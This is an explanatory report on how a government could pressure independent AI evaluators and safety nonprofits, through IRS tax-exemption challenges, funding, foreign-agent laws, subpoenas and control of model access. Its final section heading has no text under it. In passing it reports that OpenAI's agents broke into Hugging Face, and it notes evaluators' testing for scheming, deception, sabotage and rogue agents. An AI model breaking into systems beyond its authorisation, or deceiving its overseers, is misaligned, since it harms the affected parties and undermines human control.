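# Government leverage over independent AI evaluators and safety nonprofits

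## What independent AI evaluators depend on, and where a government can press

Independent AI evaluators are organisations outside the AI companies that test the companies' models or check their safety claims. Most are young and small. Many are nonprofits that depend on donations from a few foundations, some government contracts, and access to models that the AI companies can withdraw. A government has several levers over such an organisation, meaning legal or administrative powers that can raise its costs or cut off something it needs. For example, a tax authority can challenge the evaluator's charitable status, or a ministry can end a contract. Governments have used such levers against other nonprofits. The public record up to early December 2026 contains public attacks on AI evaluators and calls for foreign-agent investigations of AI advocacy groups, but no formal tax, registration or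 subpoena action against evaluators.

Evaluators' exposure to government pressure matters more than it did a year ago, because the governments that can apply that pressure have begun to rely on evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". Johnson (2026) reported in the CalMatters article *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors as a way of meeting the White House Accord, the voluntary safety commitments that six US companies signed in September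 2026.

### Evaluators, auditors and watchdogs

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI companies, describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own testing, either by re-running the tests or by checking whether they measure what they should. Tests are worth re-running when a company reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous capability threshold. Assessors can also test the model with their own methods, which may include trying to break its safeguards. Finally, they can provide specialists the company lacks, such as biologists. The Forum concedes that this last job is less about judging the company's safety claims than about adding people and expertise.

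METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, is probably the best-known evaluator. It measures how long a task AI agents can complete. According to METR's *Why donate?*, that length doubled about every seven months over six years. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside the companies might go rogue. Donations fund most of this work. METR's named supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a technical-assistance contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

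Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for what it calls scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In September 2026 it tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. It had three days, and could see the model's written reasoning on two of them. Apollo's money once came largely from philanthropy, including a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. The UK's AI safety institute also contracted it to develop tests for deception. In January 2026 Apollo left its fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project, and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The venture fund 50Y led its first investment round, though Apollo Research (2026) still expects philanthropy to support its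 governance work and some of its research.

Redwood Research, another American nonprofit, researches how to keep AI systems under control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. By July 2022, Redwood had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

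None of this is auditing in the strict sense, which means checking a company against a stated standard or commitment and reporting whether the company met it. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that nobody had yet agreed on a standard for frontier AI. People still sell AI audits, and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko he has audited around 30 AI companies. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR disclaimed any intention "to claim to have audited anything". It said a future auditing role would depend on, among other things, whether governments want to work with third parties or keep audits in-house, and whether the companies would give access, neither of which METR controls.

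A watchdog investigates or criticises companies or governments in public, usually without their cooperation. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, does this partly through its newsletter. One issue from August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered both the conduct of OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack and the White House's decision not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI. A watchdog has no access that a company could withdraw, but it is more likely than an evaluator to annoy officials directly.

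### Independence from companies and independence from government

When people in the field ask whether an evaluator is independent, they nearly always mean independent of the companies it tests. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* says outside evaluations are valuable because they are "independent from company interests". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, gives the most concrete list of conditions. Its more than 100 signatories want, at a minimum, no frontier AI company to own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment to depend on the findings.

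Those conditions leave much undecided, and evaluators have set different funding rules. METR refuses money from AI companies and gifts from their employees. Transluce, an American charity that also tests models, accepts employees' gifts and publishes their share of its revenue. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. FAR.AI, a third American research charity, charges AI companies for its services. *We are committed to transparency* explains that free work would subsidise private firms. Each choice is defensible, and METR's appears to offer the most independence, but some critics, including Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubt that passing AI wealth through a charity before it reaches the evaluator removes its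 influence.

A conflict-of-interest policy written with companies in mind does little to protect an evaluator's independence from government. A practical test is whether officials could respond to an unwelcome result, such as one that embarrasses a minister or contradicts an official claim about a favoured company, by taking away something the evaluator cannot replace. If they could, the evaluator depends on the government, even if no official has ever tried to influence its work.

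An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies and their staff can become more dependent on funding that a government can influence. It gives up a large pool of money but still has to pay people whom those companies would like to hire. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR must compete directly with the labs for talent. The remaining funders are mostly foundations, wealthy individuals and governments. Foundations and individual donors give under tax rules that the state writes and enforces. METR's government funders are British and European, and therefore foreign to an American regulator. Nothing suggests that METR has broken any rule by taking their money, but a regulator could question such ties under a foreign-agent law, which requires people or groups acting for foreigners to register and make disclosures.

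Since Apollo converted to a for-profit company, it has no charitable exemption for a tax authority to withdraw. It can also do less fundraising. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) described a group still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, with its leaders spending much of their time on the search. But Apollo now has investors and a product to sell to businesses at the forefront of building or using AI agents, some of which may be companies whose models it tests. It has tried to offset these commercial pressures by reserving two seats on its planned board for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders, and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Only one of those seats exists so far.

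Evaluators' access to models could also come to depend on government. European Union officials have drafted rules on what the European Commission may demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) explains in its comments that the draft covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. An outside expert appointed by the Commission would then need the Commission's goodwill instead of the company's.

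An evaluator can sometimes become more independent of AI companies without becoming less independent of government. Having a thousand small donors with no stake in AI would make an evaluator harder for either to pressure, but hardly any evaluator has that kind of support.

### The nonprofit forms

American law matters most here because most of the evaluators are American. The central category is 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. An organisation with this status pays no income tax on its charitable income, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office.

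The law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, must pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets each year, and mostly makes grants to others. A public charity has a wider base of support and usually does the work itself. The law presumes that a 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation unless it can show otherwise, commonly by passing a public support test. To pass, it must get at least a third of its support over five years from the public, government or other public charities. Gifts from any single donor other than government or a public charity count towards that third only up to 2 percent of the organisation's total support, and this cap applies to private foundations too. An organisation that falls below a third but stays above 10 percent can still qualify if the way it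 raises money and governs itself shows that it is publicly supported.

A private foundation can give money to a public charity with little formality. If it funds an organisation without that status, it generally has to track and report how the recipient spends the money, which many foundations prefer to avoid.

A 501(c)(4) organisation also pays no income tax, but its donors get no deduction. It may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, and it does not have to name its donors publicly. Advocacy groups use this form. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the AI safety group Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs, which are committees that spend money on elections. The form is of little use to an evaluator that wants a reputation for neutrality, though its allies and funders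 may use it.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants. The sponsor owns the money and normally follows the recommendations but doesn't have to. Part of an evaluator's income may therefore depend on a sponsor it has never dealt with, which might decline to fund a controversial recipient even when the donor still wants to.

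### Five needs and the levers that reach them

An evaluator needs five things to keep working, and a government has some way to reach each of them.

| What the evaluator needs | Lever | First effect |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A challenge to tax exemption, ending at worst in revocation, the withdrawal of exempt status | Donors and foundations hesitate |
| Money | Ending grants or contracts, attaching funding conditions, pressing donors | Hiring stops, then payroll shrinks |
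| Freedom to work with foreigners | Foreign-agent and foreign-funding laws, visa bans | Partners and staff become a legal risk |
| Staff time free of legal defence | Investigations and demands for documents | Managers and lawyers lose months |
| Access to models | Rules on who may test or audit | The evaluator has nothing to test |

A funding condition is a rule that a recipient must accept to get the money, and it may also cover what the recipient says or does with money from other sources. Any of these levers can serve an ordinary legal purpose, since charities do sometimes break tax law. Retaliation is official action taken because of what an organisation said, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from ordinary enforcement. A chilling effect can occur without any government action, as when an evaluator drops a lawful project because it fears an investigation, and it leaves almost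 no trace in public records.

People tend to underrate the fourth need. Evaluators hold a lot of other people's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality that cover non-public model access, relationships with the labs, policy work and funding. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss the work under codenames. A government demand for documents could cover this material. The evaluator would then have to choose between an expensive legal fight and handing over what it had promised companies it would protect. Either way, companies might share less with evaluators afterward.

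The fifth need is unusual because a private party controls it today. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms of one six-week project. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce also keeps the right to report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo has a longer arrangement, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the limits of its work. Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo complained in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly too far for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion.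 OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). An evaluator in that position also has to consider whether it will be invited back, and Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that no conflict-of-interest standard can remove that pressure. If governments start to decide who counts as an approved auditor, officials will hold a similar power.

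### An invented evaluator

Evaluators differ in how much financial information they publish, so an invented example helps show what government pressure could cost one. The example is a US public charity that tests frontier models and spends $20 million a year. One private foundation gives it $14 million, individual donors give $3 million, and a contract with the UK government brings in $3 million. It receives no money from AI companies.

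This evaluator looks excellent by the usual standard, independence from the companies it tests, but it is vulnerable to government pressure. The foundation supplies 70 percent of the budget, so if it withdrew out of fear, the other $6 million would cover less than four months of spending. The UK contract is 15 percent of income and comes from a foreign state. Individual donors provide another 15 percent and may well give less if they lose the tax deduction.

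The evaluator's standing as a public charity is also weaker than it looks. Under the 2 percent cap, the foundation's $14 million counts as only $400,000 of public support. If no individual gives more than the cap and the UK money counts in full, public support comes to $6.4 million out of $20 million, or 32 percent, just short of the required third. If the UK contract does not count as public support, the figure drops to roughly a fifth. This funding mix results from refusing company money and relying on one foundation. If it lasted five years, the evaluator would have to qualify under the looser test, which depends on the tax authority's judgement of the facts.

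## Tax-exempt status: how it can be challenged and what a challenge costs

An American evaluator keeps its 501(c)(3) status as long as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury Department's tax agency, accepts that it still operates as a charity. To withdraw the status, the IRS normally has to examine the organisation, which can then appeal within the agency and sue. Few charities lose their exemption this way. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) reports that the most common cause is failing to file the annual return, Form 990, for three years in a row, which leads to automatic revocation.

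### Grounds for revocation

The strictest rule is the ban on supporting or opposing election candidates, which applies no matter how little a charity spends. *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case* (Leddy, 2026) reports that a federal court rejected a settlement between the IRS and several religious organisations that would have greatly weakened this rule, so it still stands. An evaluator would come close to breaking it by rating candidates' AI policies before an election. Publishing a bad test result does not break it, even if a candidate has praised the company that built the model.

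Charities may lobby, but by default lobbying must be no "substantial part" of their activities, a phrase with no precise definition. Most charities can instead choose a dollar limit based on their total spending. The hypothetical evaluator, which spends $20 million a year, could spend up to $1 million on lobbying, including at most $250,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. It would pay a 25 percent tax on any excess, and would lose its exemption if it exceeded the limit by more than 50 percent on average over four years. Technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing does not count as lobbying. Few evaluators are likely to come near the limit.

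The rule against private benefit poses more of a problem for evaluators. A charity must serve the public and may help private parties only incidentally, but an evaluator that tests a company's model for free gives the company something it might otherwise have bought. FAR.AI charges companies partly to avoid subsidising them. An evaluator that works for free can argue that the public is the main beneficiary, which is easier to show if it publishes its results. In 1989 the US Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt American Campaign Academy, a school for campaign staff, because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans. An IRS examiner could try to compare that school with an evaluator whose confidential findings go to one or two companies.

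The IRS can also act against an organisation with a substantial illegal purpose. In 1975 it ruled that an anti-war group could not be a charity because the group urged demonstrators to break local ordinances. Protest groups that blockade data centres are more exposed to such a challenge than organisations that test models.

The last ground, conflict with public policy, comes from *Bob Jones University v. United States*. The IRS had revoked the university's exemption because it banned interracial dating among students. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the revocation by eight votes to one, reasoning that a charity may not act against fundamental public policy. To keep the ground narrow, the Court said the IRS should use it only where there could be no doubt about the policy, and noted that all three branches of government had condemned racial discrimination in education.

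The Trump administration is now building on that case. On 3 September 2026 the IRS (2026) proposed to deny exemption to any private school that discriminates by race in admissions, scholarships or other programmes, and estimated that the rule might affect up to 18,000 institutions. The proposal covers preferences meant to promote diversity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that relabelling racial preferences as inclusive "does not change their discriminatory nature". According to Gibson Dunn's *Treasury, IRS Propose Regulations Denying Tax-Exempt Status to Private Schools* (2026), comments closed on 3 November and a final rule would first apply to tax years beginning after 31 May 2027. *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules* (Shaw, 2026) reported that House Democrats, state attorneys general and law firms have urged the Treasury to withdraw or narrow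 the proposal.

The proposed rule would not apply to evaluators, because they are not schools. But the nonprofit lawyer Jeffrey Tenenbaum told The NonProfit Times that charities are anxious to learn whether the government will extend the same reasoning to other 501(c)(3) organisations (*IRS Proposes Regulations Changing Education Institution 501(c)(3) Status*). If it did, an evaluator with a fellowship reserved for particular racial groups would have reason to worry. An official would probably find it much harder to use this ground against an evaluator for publishing inconvenient results. A president's preference for fast AI development is a policy, but Congress and the courts have not endorsed it as they endorsed racial equality in schools.

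### From examination to court

*IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez 2026), written for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes three ways the IRS can look into a charity. A compliance check is voluntary and mostly concerns forms the charity has already filed. In an audit, which the IRS calls an examination, agents may go through the books and question officers and staff. An audit is the only one of the three that can lead to an ordinary revocation of tax-exempt status. A criminal investigation can involve a summons, surveillance or a search warrant, and may follow if someone makes false statements to the IRS.

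An audit can end without any change, with written advice, with a negotiated agreement, or with a proposal to revoke. If the IRS proposes revocation, the steps and time limits that Nonprofit Brief describes are these:

1. The charity has 30 days from the date of the letter to file a protest with the IRS Independent Office of Appeals, which works separately from the examiners. It keeps its exempt status while the appeal is pending. The IRS can deny the appeal conference where it believes delay would harm the government's interests, for example in a fraud case.
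2. If Appeals upholds the proposal, the IRS sends a final determination letter and the revocation takes effect.
3. The charity then has 90 days to sue under section 7428 of the tax code. It can choose the US Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, and ask for a declaration that it still qualifies.

A charity that misses the first deadline can lose its chance to go to court, because courts generally refuse to hear a section 7428 case unless the charity has exhausted its remedies inside the IRS. A charity also usually cannot sue earlier to stop an audit it considers political, because federal law largely bars judges from intervening in a tax assessment before the agency has finished. The court in Leddy's report dismissed the religious organisations' case for the same reason.

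A charity keeps its tax-exempt status while it appeals within the IRS, but loses it once the IRS issues a final revocation letter, so it has to litigate without it. Kuttner (2026), in *Trump Weaponizes IRS Against Liberal Nonprofits*, overstates this protection by writing that an organisation keeps its status during the entire appeals process, including the courts.

Donors can generally deduct gifts made before the IRS publicly announces a revocation, unless they knew it was coming. After the announcement, if the charity has sued in time, each individual can still deduct a total of up to $1,000 until the court rules, with a married couple counting as one donor. People responsible for the conduct behind the revocation get no protection. Under the IRS's standard announcements, gifts from other charities are also protected, without the $1,000 limit, but a cautious foundation would probably want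 its own legal opinion before relying on this.

Revocation normally applies only from the decision onward, but the IRS can backdate it if the charity omitted or misstated important facts, or operated in a materially different way from the one it had described. Evaluators change quickly, so an organisation that told the IRS in its application that it would do academic research, and now mostly tests commercial products under contract, should check that it has reported the change.

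Marquez mentions that the IRS can also leave a charity exempt but reclassify it from a public charity to a private foundation, an outcome evaluators could easily overlook. The invented evaluator, with public support of 32 percent or less, would be an obvious candidate. Its individual donors could then deduct cash gifts only up to 30 percent of their income, down from 60 percent. It would owe heavy taxes if it lobbied, and other foundations would have extra duties when funding it. An evaluator could reduce some of these effects by qualifying as an operating foundation, a category for foundations that do their own charitable work.

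Specialists disagree about how much an audit itself harms an organisation. Tenenbaum said in The NonProfit Times' *Threats And Bluster* that an audit probably would not drain an organisation's resources and is a poor tool for an administration that wants visible results. Audits can last for years, most end without revocation, and the law forbids the IRS from disclosing that one is taking place. The agency also has fewer people to conduct them after its staff fell from about 103,000 to an estimated 77,428 in the first months of 2025.

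His argument is persuasive for a charity with ordinary records. But an evaluator has unpublished information about several competing AI companies, and would have to decide with its lawyers what examiners may see. Because tax records are confidential, the evaluator would be better protected in an examination than under a congressional subpoena, though some of its partners may not be reassured. IRS staff cuts could also make outcomes less predictable. Eric Gorovitz, another nonprofit lawyer, told the same publication that many of the agents he now deals with lack deep expertise in the law they oversee.

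### Suspension for a terrorist designation

The US government can avoid nearly all of these steps by formally designating an organisation as supporting terrorism, which immediately suspends its exemption under section 501(p) of the tax code. Donors lose their deduction for as long as the designation lasts. The organisation cannot contest the suspension in a tax case and has to challenge the designation itself under separate rules. In a review cited by Nonprofit Brief, Tenenbaum counted roughly ten organisations affected in two decades.

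Congress wrote section 501(p) with foreign terrorism in mind, and Tenenbaum finds it hard to see how the government could lawfully use it against a group that does not support foreign terrorists. H.R. 9495 would have widened the section considerably by letting the Treasury secretary label a charity a "terrorist supporting organization" after finding that it had given material support to a designated terrorist group within the previous three years. The charity would have had 90 days to rebut the finding or recover the support before losing its exemption, and could have appealed and gone to court only later. The House passed the bill 219 to 184 in November 2024, but it stalled in the Senate.

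Representative David Kustoff, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 6800, in December 2025. The NonProfit Times reported that it was with the House Ways and Means Committee by mid-January 2026. Neither bill immediately threatens an evaluator of language models, which has no obvious dealings with terrorist groups. The greater concern is that either bill would let a political appointee make the first finding, which career examiners make in an ordinary revocation.

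### Who may ask for an audit

Congress tried in 1998 to keep politicians out of tax audits. As Nonprofit Brief explains, section 7217 of the tax code bars the president, the vice president, their staffs and most cabinet-level officials from asking the IRS, directly or through someone else, to open or drop an inquiry into a specific taxpayer. Anyone who wilfully breaks this ban faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's independent watchdog.

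The ban has several gaps. The attorney general is exempt, so the Justice Department can refer cases to the IRS. The Treasury secretary may make requests that follow from a change in tax policy, so an official who wanted to target particular groups could try to present the criteria for selecting them as policy. Outside the White House, the ban covers only cabinet-level officials, so a Treasury aide may make a request on their own initiative, though not pass on one from the secretary. Only federal prosecutors, who answer to the president, can bring a charge.

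A presidential post calling for a university to lose its exemption is harder to classify under section 7217, because anyone at the IRS can read it but it is not plainly a request to the agency. The post could still help the university later as evidence of an improper motive. For an evaluator, that may be the most practical use of section 7217, because a record of officials' statements might support its case in court even if nobody is prosecuted.

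### The record from Nixon to 2017

Presidents took an interest in other people's tax files long before section 7217 was enacted. In September 1972 Richard Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of about 490 staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent, and asked him to look into them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, and they agreed to do nothing. Between 1969 and 1973, an IRS unit called the Special Service Staff built files on 8,585 individuals and 2,873 organisations, many of them chosen for their politics. The House Judiciary Committee included misuse of the IRS in the articles of impeachment it approved against Nixon in 1974.

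The next large scandal, under Barack Obama, involved applications for exemption. From 2010, IRS staff set aside applications from groups with names such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots" for closer review. The Treasury inspector general reported in May 2013 that 96 of the 298 applications set aside for political review came from groups with such names. Of the 296 applications whose status the inspector general checked in December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 and refused none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still waiting, some for more than three years.

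In a later report, in 2017, the inspector general found that the IRS had also selected groups using left-leaning terms, among them "Progressive" and "Occupy". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* (2026) says the tax-exempt division flagged both conservative and progressive groups. The Justice Department closed its criminal inquiry in 2015 without charges. In 2017 the government apologised to a number of conservative groups and agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle a class action by more than 400 of them.

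Most of the harm in that episode came from delay, which could also hurt new evaluators. An organisation that waits three years for recognition has to raise money without being able to promise donors that their gifts are tax-deductible. Many would need a fiscal sponsor in the meantime.

Organizations can also challenge the IRS by arguing that its rules are too vague. On 30 September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed in part with Freedom Path, an advocacy group whose application for 501(c)(4) status the IRS had refused. According to KPMG's *Social welfare standards for exemption held unconstitutionally vague* (2025), the court found the standards too vague for rules that affect speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling comes from a single trial court and concerns an advocacy group's political activity, but an evaluator facing revocation on a loosely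 defined public-policy ground could make a similar argument.

### Harvard, NSPM-7 and the August 2026 plan

Harvard University was the first prominent target of Donald Trump's second term. In April 2025 Trump suggested it should lose its tax exemption and "be Taxed as a Political Entity" if it kept promoting views he described as political and ideological. He repeated the call on 2 May. No revocation has become public. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, later testified that the agency had "never" acted on the president's statements about his opponents.

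On 25 September 2025 Trump took a more formal step by signing National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and political violence. It instructs the IRS commissioner to make sure that no exempt organisations are "directly or indirectly financing political violence or domestic terrorism", and to refer any that are, along with their officers and employees, to the Justice Department where applicable. On 4 December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi followed it with a memorandum telling prosecutors to consider tax crimes in cases involving extremist groups. The NonProfit Times notes that neither document mentions section 501(p).

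Justice Department leaders had already told federal prosecutors to draft plans for investigating Open Society Foundations, the philanthropy George Soros founded, with possible charges ranging from material support for terrorism to racketeering, according to Devex's *Trump’s scrutiny of nonprofits escalates, with Soros’ OSF at the center*. Open Society denied funding terrorism, and a spokesperson said no federal agency had contacted it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Progressive Nonprofits Condemn Trump's Targeting of George Soros and His Foundations*.

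The plan that most alarmed nonprofits became public through a leak. On 27 August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that members of Bessent's inner circle were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking the exemptions of left-leaning organisations, and hoped to finish much of the work before the November midterm elections. Olson's *An Ideologically Driven Plan To Target Nonprofits?* (2026) adds that the plan envisaged civil penalties and large back payments. The reported targets included Open Society, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Kuttner lists several more, including the Athena Coalition, which campaigns against Amazon's power, and MediaJustice, which campaigns on surveillance and technology companies. Those two come closest to being AI watchdogs, but none of the organisations in these accounts evaluates AI models.

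On 2 September, Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock wrote to Bessent and Bisignano asking for the blueprint, the names of the officials who wrote it, and any communication with the IRS that section 7217 might cover (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They also asked whether Treasury officials had looked at confidential tax files, and requested answers by 15 September. The Treasury does not appear to have replied publicly. As of early December 2026, after the midterms, no news coverage reports that any of the reported targets has lost its tax-exempt status, but audits are secret and could still be in progress.

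The evidence for the August plan is thin, because Olson, Kuttner and the senators all rely on the *Post*'s report. That report is better evidence of a threat than of an action. Olson, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, and Kuttner, who writes for a liberal magazine, both consider the plan legally suspect. By contrast, a grand jury has indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center on accusations that it funnelled donations to extremist groups. Critics call the case politically motivated, and a judge has refused to dismiss it. The criminal prosecution would not by itself end the center's tax exemption.

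The administration presents its efforts as law enforcement. In May 2026 Bessent told reporters that an IRS and FBI inquiry into who funds antifa, a loose far-left movement, had made "substantial progress". He argued that foundations should know the organisations they fund and are responsible "if a grant recipient is violent" (The Washington Times, 2026). Congressional Republicans have made a broader case for oversight. In January 2026 every Republican on the Ways and Means Committee urged the IRS to take "a more hands-on approach" to nonprofits. Sean Clerget, a former tax counsel for the committee's Republicans, told Bloomberg Government that nonprofits "aren't all soup kitchens" and that the sector is too large to leave alone.

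Much of this is reasonable. A foundation that knowingly pays for violence should lose its exemption, as the tax code already provides. The problem is how officials would choose whom to examine. The senators object that NSPM-7 treats views such as anti-capitalism as warning signs of terrorism, and the *Post*'s list, if accurate, includes several groups known mainly for criticising corporations. A watchdog that campaigns against AI companies is fairly similar to those groups, while an evaluator that only publishes measurements fits neither description.

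On 3 September 2026 Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Terri Sewell introduced the PROOF Act, which would write into law protections for nonprofits under examination. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of government power, sued the IRS and the Treasury on 29 April 2026 for records of how they are carrying out NSPM-7, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. Internal Revenue Service*. It has also asked a court to order several departments to release any lists of targeted nonprofits, according to its *Demanding transparency on the administration’s nonprofit “enemies” lists*.

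The reported plan could harm its targets even if nobody carries it out. Samuel Handwerger, who teaches tax policy at the University of Maryland, ranked the risks to them for the *Post*, in comments that Olson quotes. He thought the greatest risk was that banks would drop them, followed by frightened donors and grantmakers, then the cost of an examination, with actual revocation "a distant fourth".

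### Changes to Form 990

The August plan may never lead to anything, but changes to Form 990, the annual return, could affect every evaluator that files it. The form is public and shows a charity's finances, leaders and highest salaries. In April 2026 the Treasury Department announced that it would revise the form to collect more information about fiscal sponsorship and government funding. It acknowledged that fiscal sponsorship is lawful and long established, but argued that some arrangements may hide who runs a project and who controls the money.

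Several evaluators began inside another charity, so the change could affect how new ones start. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of HR 9721* (2026) notes that neither the tax code nor the regulations define a fiscal sponsorship arrangement, so the Treasury will have to decide what counts. Rules on foreign money may follow. According to EY (2026), the plan grew out of congressional hearings, and witnesses at the latest one, in February 2026, called for more disclosure of foreign donations. Extra reporting on British and European funding would probably mean little new work for METR, which already names its funders, but it would give a hostile official a convenient list of organisations to question.

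A third possible change is a new question about leaders' legal records. CBS News' *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions* reported in August 2026 that officials were considering it. According to Nonprofit Brief's *The IRS May Ask Your 990 About Leaders' Criminal Convictions* (2026), a charity would have to disclose whether any officer, director or trustee had a conviction for fraud, tax evasion or certain other offences in the previous ten years, or a civil judgment in some securities cases, but would not have to name the person. The Treasury had not formally proposed the question by late August.

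Covington's *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (2026) says that any major change to the form will probably require proposed regulations and public comment, and that the last big redesign dates from 2008. An evaluator therefore has time to comment and to make sure that its website, grant agreements and returns describe it consistently.

### What revocation would cost the invented evaluator

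The hypothetical evaluator receives $14 million a year from one foundation, $3 million from individuals and $3 million from the UK government. Suppose the IRS revokes its tax exemption and it continues as an ordinary taxable corporation.

Income tax would probably be the smallest cost. The federal rate for corporations is 21 percent, but it applies to profit, and this evaluator spends nearly everything it receives. If it ended the year with a $1 million surplus, all of it taxable, it would owe $210,000. It might owe less, since many of its donations could count as gifts, which are not taxable income.

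That calculation might not hold if the foundation paid three years of support, $42 million, at once. With the other $6 million, the evaluator would receive $48 million in a year in which it spends $20 million. If the IRS treated the whole grant as income when it arrived, the apparent profit would be $28 million and the tax $5.9 million. The evaluator would have good arguments against that treatment, but asking for annual payments would be much safer.

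The loss of deductions would hurt the evaluator more. From 2026, a deduction saves the highest-income donors at most 35 cents per dollar, according to The NonProfit Times. A donor at that rate who lost the deduction and wanted to keep the same after-tax cost would cut the gift by 35 percent. Individual gifts would fall from $3 million to $1.95 million if every donor did this, and to zero if they all stopped giving. Gifts from donor-advised funds would be especially uncertain, because the sponsoring charity would have to supervise the spending and might refuse.

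A lawsuit under section 7428 would protect only a small part of donors' gifts. If 100 people each gave $30,000, the law would protect $1,000 of each gift while the case lasted, or $100,000 out of $3 million.

The foundation is itself tax-exempt, so it would not lose a deduction. It could legally keep funding the evaluator if it followed a procedure called expenditure responsibility. Before paying, it would have to check whether the evaluator could use the money properly and sign an agreement limiting the grant to charitable purposes. Afterwards it would have to collect regular reports on the spending and send the details to the IRS. If it skipped these steps, it would owe a tax of 20 percent of the grant, or $2.8 million on $14 million, and a further 100 percent if it did not correct the failure. The evaluator would also lose flexibility, because it could not easily use money granted for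 an agreed purpose to cover a sudden legal bill.

The table assumes that the new paperwork costs the foundation and the evaluator a combined $200,000 a year. It leaves out legal fees and the case of a large grant paid at once.

| Annual cost if the foundation stays | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | $0 | $210,000 |
| Lost individual gifts | $1,050,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Expenditure responsibility | $200,000 | $200,000 |
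| Total | $1,250,000 | $3,410,000 |
| Share of the $20 million budget | 6 percent | 17 percent |

An evaluator could survive losses of that size by hiring less, and the UK contract does not depend on American tax status. Losing the foundation, however, would cost another $14 million. The foundation's board might have no objection to the evaluator's work and still decide that the extra duties, or the attention, were not worth it. Even a willing foundation that had never funded a non-charity might need several months to take advice, write a new agreement and get its board's approval. Each month without the foundation's money would leave the evaluator about $1.2 million short, so the evaluator would do well to settle these terms with the foundation while its own exemption is still secure.

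## Foreign-funding laws outside the United States and what they did to research bodies

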